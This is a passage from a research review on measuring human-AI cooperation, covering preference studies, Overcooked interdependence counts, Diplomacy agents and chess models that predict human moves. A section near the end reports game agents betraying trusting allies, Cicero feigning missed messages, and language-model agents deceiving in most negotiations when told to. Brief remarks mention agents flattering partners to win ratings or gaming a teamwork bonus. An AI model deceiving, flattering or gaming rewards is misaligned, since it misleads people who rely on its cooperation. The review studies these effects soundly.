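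In the first of three studies, 101 people played 12 one-minute games with these four agents. After every game they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed, and after every two games they said which of the last two agents they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to every outcome, so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people each played once with a single agent, then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Politeness is a less likely explanation for this choice than for an answer to a question, because the choice affected a game in which participants still earned money for points.

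The table shows how perceived warmth, perceived competence and the participant's own score predicted these preferences when McKee and colleagues analyzed all three together. Each number is the odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation in that predictor. An odds ratio of 3, for example, turns even odds of preferring an agent into three to one. A number below 1 means that people were less likely to prefer the agent as the predictor increased.

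| Study | Participants | Warmth | Own score | Competence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, original rules | 101 | 3.02 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 2, no losses | 99 | 5.56 | 1.50 | 0.80 |
| 3, play again or alone | 301 | 2.27 | 1.47 | not significant |

Warmth was the strongest predictor in all three studies, though score still mattered in each. Some features of the experiment favour warmth over score. The screen showed only the three latest coins anyone had picked up and no running total, so people had to guess how well they were doing. Warmth and preference are also both opinions, which the same person gave within minutes of each other. A warmth rating probably also partly reflects the score, since an agent that never takes your coins seems nicer and leaves you with more points.

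The researchers designed the agents to differ, so people's preferences among them can be compared with that difference instead of with another opinion. People preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones, and of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one. Some participants were furious with the selfish agents, and one wrote of feeling "anger and hatred towards this green character".

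McKee and colleagues had not expected competence to count against an agent, and they call for further research on it. One plausible explanation is that a skilled selfish player takes more of your coins. In Hanabi, where a partner's skill can only help you, competence seems to be an advantage. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 94 students rated how cooperative their Hanabi partners were. These ratings correlated more strongly with perceived competence (0.67 to 0.84, depending on the partner) than with perceived warmth (0.43 to 0.59).

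### What players want besides winning

Players can also have goals that the official score leaves out. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this in Honor of Kings, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a match. The most common answer, ahead of winning, was a high MVP score, which is the game's rating of individual performance. Other popular goals were taking part in more team fights, having more highlights (such as killing several opponents in quick succession), and collecting more resources.

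The researchers started from Wukong, an agent trained to win, and retrained it to help with the four goals besides winning. A model that had learned from human play stood in for a person. When the researchers simply added this model's success to the agent's reward, the agent was rewarded for things its partner would have achieved anyway, and it learned to follow the partner around for the entire game. Its win rate fell so far that the researchers didn't test it with people.

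Their solution was to reward the agent only for what it added. They first let the stand-in play with the original agent and trained a network to predict how well it would achieve its goals from each situation. The benefit of an action is then

$$\Delta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G^H \mid s,a\big] - V_0(s)$$

*G*ᴴ is the partner's later success at the four goals, and *V*₀(*s*) is the success expected from situation *s* with the original agent. Only actions with a positive Δ contributed to this part of the training. The agent also kept its original reward for playing well, and it spent half of the training in teams without the stand-in so it wouldn't forget how to win.

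In the final test, each of the 30 players took part in 20 matches with four copies of either the original or the retrained agent as teammates, without knowing which. Half the players ranked in the top 1% and the other half in the top 30%.

| Result | Top 1%, original | Top 1%, retrained | Top 30%, original | Top 30%, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.9 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
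| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

People won less often with the retrained agent but enjoyed the game much more. The improvement in the ratings is far too large to be chance. If each group divided its 300 matches equally between the agents, the stronger players won eight fewer matches with the retrained agent and the weaker players six fewer, which could easily be chance. But the win rate also fell slightly over 10,000 simulated games, so retraining probably does lower it a little.

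The instructions may have contributed to this result by telling participants that the agents would help them achieve their individual goals. Participants therefore knew what to look for, even though they didn't know which agent they had. Winning also paid only $2 on top of the $5 for each match, so the lower win rate cost players about ten cents a match. People with more money at stake might have been less forgiving.

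### Why liking a partner isn't compatibility either

These experiments show that a score can miss a lot of what people care about, but a rating depends on more than the partner. It also depends on the person giving it, as with the experts and novices who disagreed about Other-Play, and on the result of the game. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes 21 games that people played with an AI teammate. Those who won rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 out of 6 on average, and those who lost or drew rated it at 1.94. Cohesive teams may win more, but winning may also make people think better of any team.

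Ratings may also depend on whether people know that their partner was a program. In the Hanabi experiment with 94 students, the average rating for cooperativeness was 4.1 out of 6 for human partners, 3.7 for a rule-based agent and 2.4 for a learned agent that had trained only with the rule-based one. After the games but before the questionnaire, the researchers told participants whether their partner had been a person or a program. Some of the small difference between the human and rule-based partners may therefore reflect participants' opinion of programs in general. That opinion can't explain the much larger difference between the two agents, because both were programs.

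Most of the ratings are also first impressions. Participants in the third Coins study had played with the agent for one minute, and those in both experiments by Siu and colleagues had played three or four games with it. In the 2021 experiment, scores rose from the first set of games to the second, so people were still learning while they formed their opinions. With more games, people may find a strange partner less irritating as they learn its habits, or like a charming one less as the novelty fades. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* has separate questionnaires for a partner's behaviour in one encounter and for the sense of being a team that develops over repeated encounters, but its Hanabi players had only two games with each partner.

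People may also like a partner for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. The prosocial agents in Coins were popular, but one participant described one as "easy to pick on", and another admitted to stealing its coins. An agent that lets a person take advantage of it can earn a high rating while the two cooperate badly. A teammate in Honor of Kings that hands over resources makes the player feel successful, whether or not this helps the team.

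McKee and colleagues suggest that preferences could serve as a training objective, but they warn that a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". An agent trained on ratings might learn to flatter its partner. They also call preferences "not a panacea", because measuring them doesn't solve the problem of aligning AI with human values and keeping it under human control.

Records of play offer a partial check, because they show whether people could use what a partner told them. Fukushima and colleagues examined games between people and three Hanabi agents, two of which chose hints by reasoning about which action each hint should prompt. Based on the literal content of the hints, the cards people played had a similar chance of failure with all three agents (38% to 41%). The actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% to 34.4% and was highest with the agent that didn't reason this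 way.

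## Counting the actions in which partners rely on each other

Records of play can also show how a team earned its score. Two cooks who deliver six soups in Overcooked may have passed every onion between them, or each may have made three soups while ignoring the other. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that many joint plans in Overcooked earn similar returns. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the times when one player's action makes the other's possible. It calls such a pair of actions a constructive interdependence if the pair also helps the team reach its goal.

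### Finding the pairs in a recorded game

The method uses STRIPS, a way of describing actions that dates from 1971. Each action has three lists of facts: its preconditions, which must be true before a player can take the action, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false. The researchers translate every action in a recorded game into this form. They then look for pairs in which

$$\mathrm{add}(a_j^{\,t}) \subseteq \mathrm{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}), \qquad i \neq j$$

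Player *j*, the giver, acts at time *t*, and player *i*, the receiver, acts *k* timesteps later. Under the formula, everything the giver's action makes true must be a precondition of the receiver's action.

Suppose a person puts an onion on an empty counter at timestep 40, and the agent picks it up at timestep 46. Putting it down makes "onion on counter" true and "counter empty" false. Picking it up requires "onion on counter" to be true, so the two actions form a pair. The pair must then pass two tests:

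- **It reaches the goal.** The onion has to end up in a soup that the team delivers. If the agent leaves it on another counter until time runs out, the pair doesn't count.
- **It doesn't loop.** The giver must not get the onion back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. If the agent returns the onion and the person cooks it, neither exchange counts, because the team gained nothing by passing it back and forth.

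Pairs that fail either test are non-constructive.

The second test can reject a useful exchange. In the extended version of their paper, Biswas and colleagues imagine a nurse who frees their hands by giving a medical kit to a colleague, then takes it back to treat a patient. They would keep this exchange by recording that the nurse passed the kit on temporarily, so somebody has to decide in advance which loops are useful.

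### Required and optional cooperation

*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) defines a task as requiring cooperation if a team can complete it but no single member could do so alone. In other tasks, according to the paper, a second agent only makes the work more efficient. Sometimes cooperation is required because the agents have different abilities, as when a parcel needs a plane to reach another city and a truck to reach the address.

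In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, both cooks have the same abilities, but one can reach only the onions and dishes and the other only the pots and the serving area. In Counter Circuit, cooperation is optional because a cook can make soup alone by carrying onions around the long central counter. Passing the onions across the counter saves walking if the other cook picks them up.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) similarly distinguishes required from optional reliance in teams of people and robots. Its observations suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle optional reliance.

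### Scores and exchanges in games with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students from their university, five of them for a pilot. Most had never played Overcooked. They played in both kitchens with agents trained by four methods: fictitious co-play, the maximum-entropy population method, and two newer methods, HSP and COLE. All four methods train an agent with varied artificial partners. The first table gives the averages for Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional.

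| Agent | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Attempts the agent ignored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
| Maximum-entropy population | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |

The second gives them for Forced Coordination, where it is required.

| Agent | Score | Constructive interdependencies | Attempts the agent ignored |
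|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| Maximum-entropy population | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

Score and constructive interdependence correlated at 0.81 in Forced Coordination but at only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. A team's score in Counter Circuit is therefore a poor indicator of how much the partners relied on each other. For example, the best teams with the maximum-entropy agent scored 80 there with fewer than 1.3 constructive interdependencies.

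The high correlation in Forced Coordination is largely to be expected, because every soup there needs three onions and a dish to cross the counter, which makes four exchanges. At the usual 20 points per soup, the averages in the second table work out to 3.9 to 4.0 constructive interdependencies per soup for every agent. The count therefore gives almost no information beyond the score in that kitchen.

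The same calculation for Counter Circuit gives between 0.4 and 0.9 exchanges per soup. Fictitious co-play has the highest rate and the lowest score. Its teams made few soups but relied on each other more per soup than COLE's teams did. Since an exchange counts only if the soup reaches the serving area, the total number of exchanges partly measures how many soups a team delivered.

Many exchanges in Counter Circuit led nowhere. COLE's teams averaged 6.29 non-constructive interdependencies, more than three times the number of constructive ones.

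### What counts as an ignored attempt

The last column of each table depends on a broad definition of an attempt to cooperate. Biswas and colleagues count any action that could enable one by the partner, such as putting an onion on a counter. But people also put onions down to free their hands, or because they have changed their minds. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agent can't make soup without the person's onions, more than a third of these attempts failed. The agent may not have needed another onion, or time may have run out. Some of the 70% to 98% of attempts that failed in Counter Circuit probably did so for similar reasons.

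*Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, uses a stricter definition. It scores agents separately on starting and responding to collaboration, and it counts a request as correct only if the requested action advances the task. *CollabBench* (2026) has an evaluator rate the quality of an agent's interaction with its partner without considering task completion. The evaluator must judge whether an action was meant to help or only happened to be useful.

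Biswas and colleagues also ran a test in which the partner's intention was known. In Counter Circuit, they paired each agent with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook and serve. Over 50 games, COLE ignored 89% of these offers, the maximum-entropy agent ignored 76%, and HSP and fictitious co-play ignored them all.

COLE's teams averaged 0.60 constructive interdependencies, compared with 4.43 if both cooks had followed the plan. The maximum-entropy agent's teams averaged 0.83 out of a possible 6.59, though the 0.83 comes from the paper's table and its text gives 1.83. These averages are better evidence that the agents miss invitations to cooperate than the games with people are.

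HSP and fictitious co-play also scored 0 with the scripted cook. Ignoring the onions can't fully explain those scores, because a cook in this kitchen can make soup alone. The scripted cook may have been in their way, or the agents may have been waiting for it to do something else.

### Equal scores with a copy

COLE and HSP both scored 120 when paired with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, but COLE's pair had 10.23 constructive interdependencies and HSP's had 1.82, or about 1.7 and 0.3 per soup.

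COLE scored 76 with people in the same kitchen, much higher than HSP's 41. The self-play counts don't put the agents in the same order as their scores with people. Copies of the maximum-entropy agent had 1.05 constructive interdependencies, fewer than HSP's, but that agent scored 50 with people. Four agents are too few to tell whether the count predicts anything about play with human partners that the self-play score does not.

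### When working separately is the better plan

A low count isn't necessarily a fault. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that passing onions is more efficient but can fail if the partner doesn't join in. Carrying your own onions, like choosing safe in the left-or-right game, earns a reasonable score with almost anyone. Two strangers with a minute to cook may do well to take a pot each and stay out of each other's way.

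Relying on a partner can also make teamwork worse. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, had 72 people search for disaster victims with a virtual robot. In one version, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate drop-off point. In the other, they shared all eight victims and one drop-off point. In the shared version, people trusted the robot less and had a higher workload, and the team performed worse.

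However, the robot in that version also couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it had to ask for help. The experiment can't separate the effect of depending on a partner from the effect of having a less capable one.

The students in the Overcooked experiment seem to have been fairly content. After each round, Biswas and colleagues asked them whether their partner had responded to their attempts to work together. In Counter Circuit, the average answer was 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral 3. The researchers take this as a warning against relying on people's impressions, because the recorded actions included so little cooperation. But they also say that some participants preferred to act alone, and those participants may have been satisfied with a partner who did the same.

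### Help that involves no handover

In Overcooked, the method counts only objects that pass from one cook to the other, so it does not count stepping aside in a narrow corridor or leaving the nearer pot to a partner. Such behaviour matters to people, and Jha and colleagues attributed their agent's high ratings partly to it. Johnson and colleagues' examples of optional help include warnings ("Watch your step") and progress reports ("I'm running late"), neither of which involves handing over an object.

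The definition itself is broader. In an imagined rescue, Biswas and colleagues count a firefighter finding a victim, because a nurse can't go to the victim without knowing the location. They also count putting out a fire, which cuts the nurse's treatment time from 100 timesteps to 20. To apply the method to a new game, researchers have to list in advance every fact through which one player might help another, and any kind of help they leave out isn't counted.

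Hanabi would be a difficult case. Its rules let a player play any card at any time, so a hint is never a precondition for playing one. Researchers would have to add a fact such as "the player knows that this card is playable". To decide when that fact is true, they would need to know how the player interprets hints.

### Adding interdependence to the reward

Biswas and colleagues attribute the low counts partly to training. When cooperation is optional, agents can earn points by working separately, and they seldom explore the joint strategies that might earn more. Putting an onion on the counter, for example, earns nothing extra until the partner has learned to pick it up.

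They therefore tried rewarding the exchanges directly:

$$r_{\text{modified}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{teaming}}$$

Here *r*_task is the ordinary reward and *r*_teaming measures constructive interdependence. The researchers set α to 0.3 and trained three of the four kinds of agent, all except COLE, for 5 million timesteps. Constructive interdependence rose steadily during training with the new reward but hardly changed with the ordinary reward. Task scores stayed about the same.

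The agents could therefore learn to rely on their partners more without losing points, at least with the partners they had in training. Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report no games between the retrained agents and people. An agent might also learn to pass things just to earn the bonus. The rule against loops stops it from earning anything by passing one onion back and forth, but it could still hand its partner a new onion when carrying the onion to the pot itself would be quicker.

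## Replacing one player among several: Diplomacy and a conquest game

In a game with more than two players, researchers can test one agent of type A among players of type B, then one of type B among players of type A. If A is simply the stronger player, it should do well in both arrangements. If it does well only when most of the other players are copies of itself, its strength depends on who else is playing. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) calls a test "visitor mode" when the agents under evaluation are in the minority, as an agent that joins people's games would be, and "resident mode" when they are in the majority.

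Much of this work uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each command a European power just before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All players reveal their orders at the same time. Players form alliances because a unit can support another player's attack, but the alliances tend to break because only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

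If nobody reaches 18 centres, researchers usually divide the win in proportion to the square of each player's centre count. For example, four survivors with 13, 9, 7 and 5 centres would get 52%, 25%, 15% and 8%. The shares add up to 100%, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

### DORA as a resident and as a visitor

In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone. They first tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the 26 scored games. DORA still averaged 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

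The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't extend to seven-player Diplomacy, where DORA's results depended heavily on the other six players. The researchers compared DORA with two agents built from human games. DipNet imitates human players, while SearchBot starts from an imitation of human play and improves on it by looking ahead. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, which averaged 26.6% in 116 anonymous games with people on a Diplomacy website. The table gives the average score of one agent among six copies of another.

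| Single agent | Among six DORAs | Among six SearchBots | Among six DipNets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DORA | – | 11.0% | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | 1.1% | – | 49.4% |
| DipNet | 0.0% | 0.8% | – |
| Self-play from a human-trained start | 3.2% | 36.3% | 45.6% |

When DORA played alone among SearchBots, it scored slightly less than an equal share, although it looks far stronger than SearchBot in the first column. DORA beat the weaker DipNets, but SearchBot scored more than twice as much against them.

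Bakhtin and colleagues explain this by the way support works. When two allies attack a third player, one unit has to attack and the other has to support exactly that attack. Either unit can take either role, but the plan fails if both choose the same one. The same left-or-right problem arises on many parts of the map. DORA also did poorly with other DORAs. When the researchers trained a second one from a different random start, each scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other. We can't tell from these scores whether the cause was clashing conventions or just unfamiliarity. Gessler and colleagues found that unfamiliarity caused much of the cross-play gap in Overcooked.

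The last row of the table shows an agent that started from networks trained on human games and then improved by self-play. It did badly among DORAs but very well among SearchBots, so self-play can build on human conventions instead of replacing them.

### A penalty for departing from human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a more direct remedy. Their agent weighs the value of a move against how unlikely a person would be to make it. Let *u*(*a*) be the expected score from move *a*, and let τ(*a*) be the probability that a model of human play assigns to it. The agent chooses its own probabilities π to maximise

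$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human model, weighted by λ, much like the penalty that kept Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi proxies close to human play. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't help, which means that *u*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) is the same for every move. Solving for π gives

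$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\!\big(u(a)/\lambda\big)$$

Take three moves with values 1, 2 and 0 that people choose 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. With λ = 1, their weights are 0.7*e* ≈ 1.90, 0.2*e*² ≈ 1.48 and 0.1. Dividing each weight by the total of 3.48 gives the third row below.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Agent, λ = 10 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
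| Agent, λ = 1 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Agent, λ = 0.1 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 |

With a large λ, the agent plays almost exactly like the human model, and with a small λ, it nearly always plays the most valuable move. The first two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.8. The agent never plays a move that the human model gives zero probability, however valuable that move is.

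In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do at the same time. The program therefore computes policies for all seven players, repeatedly adjusting each one in response to the others.

Jacob and colleagues tested single agents among six imitations of human players. The agent's search penalised departures from human play, and λ set the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored slightly higher and predicted human orders better than the same search with no penalty, so a small penalty did not weaken the agent in games with these imitations. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

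### Diplodocus in a tournament with people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* builds the penalty into self-play training. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, as if some followed human habits closely and others mostly played for points. But after the first turn, it chooses its own moves with λ at 0.0001.

That is a very light penalty. Scores here are fractions of a win, so a move that gains one percentage point adds 0.01. By the formula, this raises the odds of choosing the move by about 10% if λ is 0.1, but multiplies them by *e*¹⁰⁰ if λ is 0.0001. The human model therefore affects Diplodocus mainly through its predictions of other players' moves, and much less by restraining the agent's own moves.

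The researchers tested two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Diplodocus-High had trained with a heavier penalty than Diplodocus-Low. A third agent, BRBot, had learned to score as much as possible against imitations of people, much like the clone-trained agent in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiment. Each agent played 50 games. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which. The researchers paid participants by the hour so nobody would profit from colluding. The rankings cover the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games, and adjust for the strength of the opponents and the country played.

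| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 | 32 |

DORA did about as well among people as it had among SearchBots. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is probably not luck. Its lead over BRBot could easily be luck. The researchers acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

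Diplodocus is good evidence that self-play can produce an agent that plays well in games with humans if training keeps it close to human conventions. Starting from human play may not be enough. In a separate test among a mixed pool of artificial agents, a version of DORA that began with human-trained networks but then trained without that constraint averaged 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

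Three expert players also reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played in them. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. One expert most wanted Diplodocus-High as a partner, while another ranked it last because it seemed "very much in it for itself". The second expert would have loved to play in a game with DORA because it would have made winning easier.

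Diplomacy rewards agents for using other players as well as for cooperating with them, so Hanabi is a cleaner test of whether the penalty helps a partner. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) had 56 people of mixed ability play one game with each of three partners. Teams averaged 17.18 points with a human-regularised agent, 16.73 with an agent trained with a clone but no penalty, and 14.54 with a human expert. The difference between the two agents wasn't significant.

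Hu and colleagues then had experts play repeatedly with both agents. Their scores averaged 22.23 with the regularised agent and 21.21 with the other (p = .097). The penalty may help, but the evidence from Hanabi is weak that it improves on simply training with models that imitate people.

### One person among three language models

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the tournament's arrangement by placing one person among agents. It introduces a conquest game based on Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions and sees only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages. Players can also send troops to help an opponent, but promises are not binding.

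Forty students and faculty members played 82 games, with one person facing three agents run by language models in each game. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions twice with a language model in the person's seat, once using a mixture of six models from 2025 and early 2026 and once using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six. If all four players were equally strong, each would win 25% of the time.

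| Player in the seat | People | Mixture of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises to receive troops, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements of any kind, per deal | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
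| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Different opponents approached | 1.94 | 1.60 | 1.88 |

People won significantly more often than the mixture of models and about as often as Gemini. Their rate of closing deals was 73.5% (83.5% in one passage of the paper), and both figures are well below the models' rates. People bargained harder and made simpler deals. They received more than five promises of troops for each one they gave, while Gemini gave about twice as many as it received.

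People and Gemini had similar win rates but negotiated very differently. Gemini resembled people mainly in how many opponents it approached and how readily it attacked players it had negotiated with. A model that replaced a person could win about as often and still be a noticeably more generous ally.

The paper's summary describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents. People were significantly less reliable than Gemini, but their difference from the mixture of models could easily be due to chance (p = .43). People's behaviour may also have depended on their opponents, because agents that accept most offers give a person little reason to offer troops in return. The same person might be more generous with other people. Games with one model among three people would show how the models fare when most players bargain as people do, but O'Neill and colleagues did not run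 any.

### Winning at other people's expense

An agent can also win because people mistakenly trust it. In Dharna, Lu and colleagues' collection *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a no-press game where Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus first moved into an Austrian home centre, which players often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical reason, which Zijlstra took as an offer to work together. He accepted and left Austria slightly exposed, and Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

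The attack may not have been part of a plan to deceive. Diplodocus recalculates its moves each turn, and one of the experts who reviewed the tournament noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances just as often. The result is the same for the ally either way. Human players also betray each other in Diplomacy, so a betrayal doesn't make an agent unlike them, but it does mean that a high score among people isn't evidence that they benefited from playing with the agent.

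Cicero, a later agent that negotiates in English, is a similar case. Its designers kept its messages consistent with its plans, so it rarely lied about its next move. According to Zijlstra, it often stopped writing to players it was about to harm. If their help was still useful afterwards, it apologised for not having seen their message in time, and many players forgave it.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen games between people and Cicero. Cicero won nearly all of them, although it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players. In 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the most helpful form of messaging gained a player only about 0.2 supply centres, which was indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's victories are therefore better evidence of its tactical skill than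 of its ability to cooperate.

Adding up everyone's points, which helped in the game between a pedestrian and a vehicle, doesn't help in Diplomacy because the total is always 100%. If an agent averages 27%, the six people average about 12% each, whether the agent was loyal or treacherous to its allies. Telling the two apart would require checking whether the agent's allies did better than players it left alone.

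The tournament's anonymity also protected a treacherous player. In ordinary play, people remember who betrayed them and choose their allies accordingly, but these participants couldn't recognise the agent in the next game. If they could, the agent might find fewer allies after its first few victories.

Language models can win more often by deceiving, at least when they play each other. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to use deception if necessary, the agents deceived someone in 83% of negotiations, up from 21%, and kept fewer of their agreements. Their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%.

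## Predicting human moves in chess, and partnering weaker players

Diplomacy researchers checked how well agents such as DORA predicted human orders. Chess researchers have taken this kind of test much further. They use move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a model picks the move that the human player made:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat a(s_i, r_i) = a_i\big]$$

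Here *s*ᵢ is a position from a recorded game, *r*ᵢ is the player's rating, *a*ᵢ is the move the player made, and *â* is the move with the highest probability under the model. The bracket equals 1 if the two moves match and 0 otherwise.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, explain why chess suits this measure. Chess programs, or engines, have been stronger than the best people since about 2005, so a program can be skilled enough to match even the strongest player's moves. People played over a billion games online in 2019 alone, and websites record every move. Players also have ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time, according to Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*.

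### Human strength without human moves

Chess engines became too strong to be fun to play against, so websites weaken them, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they look. A weakened engine can be an even match for an average player. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to know whether it also plays like a human of that level.

They took 10,000 games from the website Lichess for each of nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1900. They left out the first five moves by each player, which many people know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This gave about 500,000 positions per level.

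Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched. Weakening it did not make it play more like a weak player. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and even for fairly weak players, the strongest version predicted moves best.

Leela, an open-source engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by self-play, so the researchers could get weaker versions from earlier in its training. The version that matched human moves best did so 46% of the time. Another matched 40% whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900, so it didn't resemble any of these groups in particular. The 46% limit applies only to these tests, since Tang and colleagues later measured 48.7% for a version of Leela on moves by players rated 2000 or more.

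McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, which uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned to predict people's moves rather than to win. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games at one rating level. Maia correctly predicted 46% to 52% of players' moves, and each version was most accurate for players rated near the level it was trained on. Even the least accurate combination, the 1900 version predicting players rated 1100, predicted moves as well as the best version of Leela.

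Maia chose its moves without tree search, or trying out possible continuations before deciding. Search accounts for much of an engine's strength, but adding a small amount to Maia lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3

Maia's nine separate models can give an odd picture of how people improve. They may predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next level will blunder, and players above them will find it again. Tang and colleagues therefore trained Maia-2 as a single model that takes both players' ratings into account. In 27% of sampled positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Maia-2 correctly predicted 53.25% of the moves in its own test set, almost 2 percentage points more than Maia did.

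Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game as a text in which each move is a word. Their model, Allie, learned from 91 million games to predict moves, thinking times and resignations. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual times. It resigned in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on.

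*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) presents Maia-3, which holds the current record for predicting human moves. The model takes the previous seven positions as input, as well as the current one. The table compares the models on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game.

| Model | Human moves matched |
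|---|---:|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 is at a disadvantage here because it was trained on slower games and takes only the current position as input. Maia-3's lead over Allie is more convincing, since both were trained on blitz games and both take earlier moves as input. Maia-3 also has less than a quarter as many parameters as Allie.

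### Does search make predictions worse?

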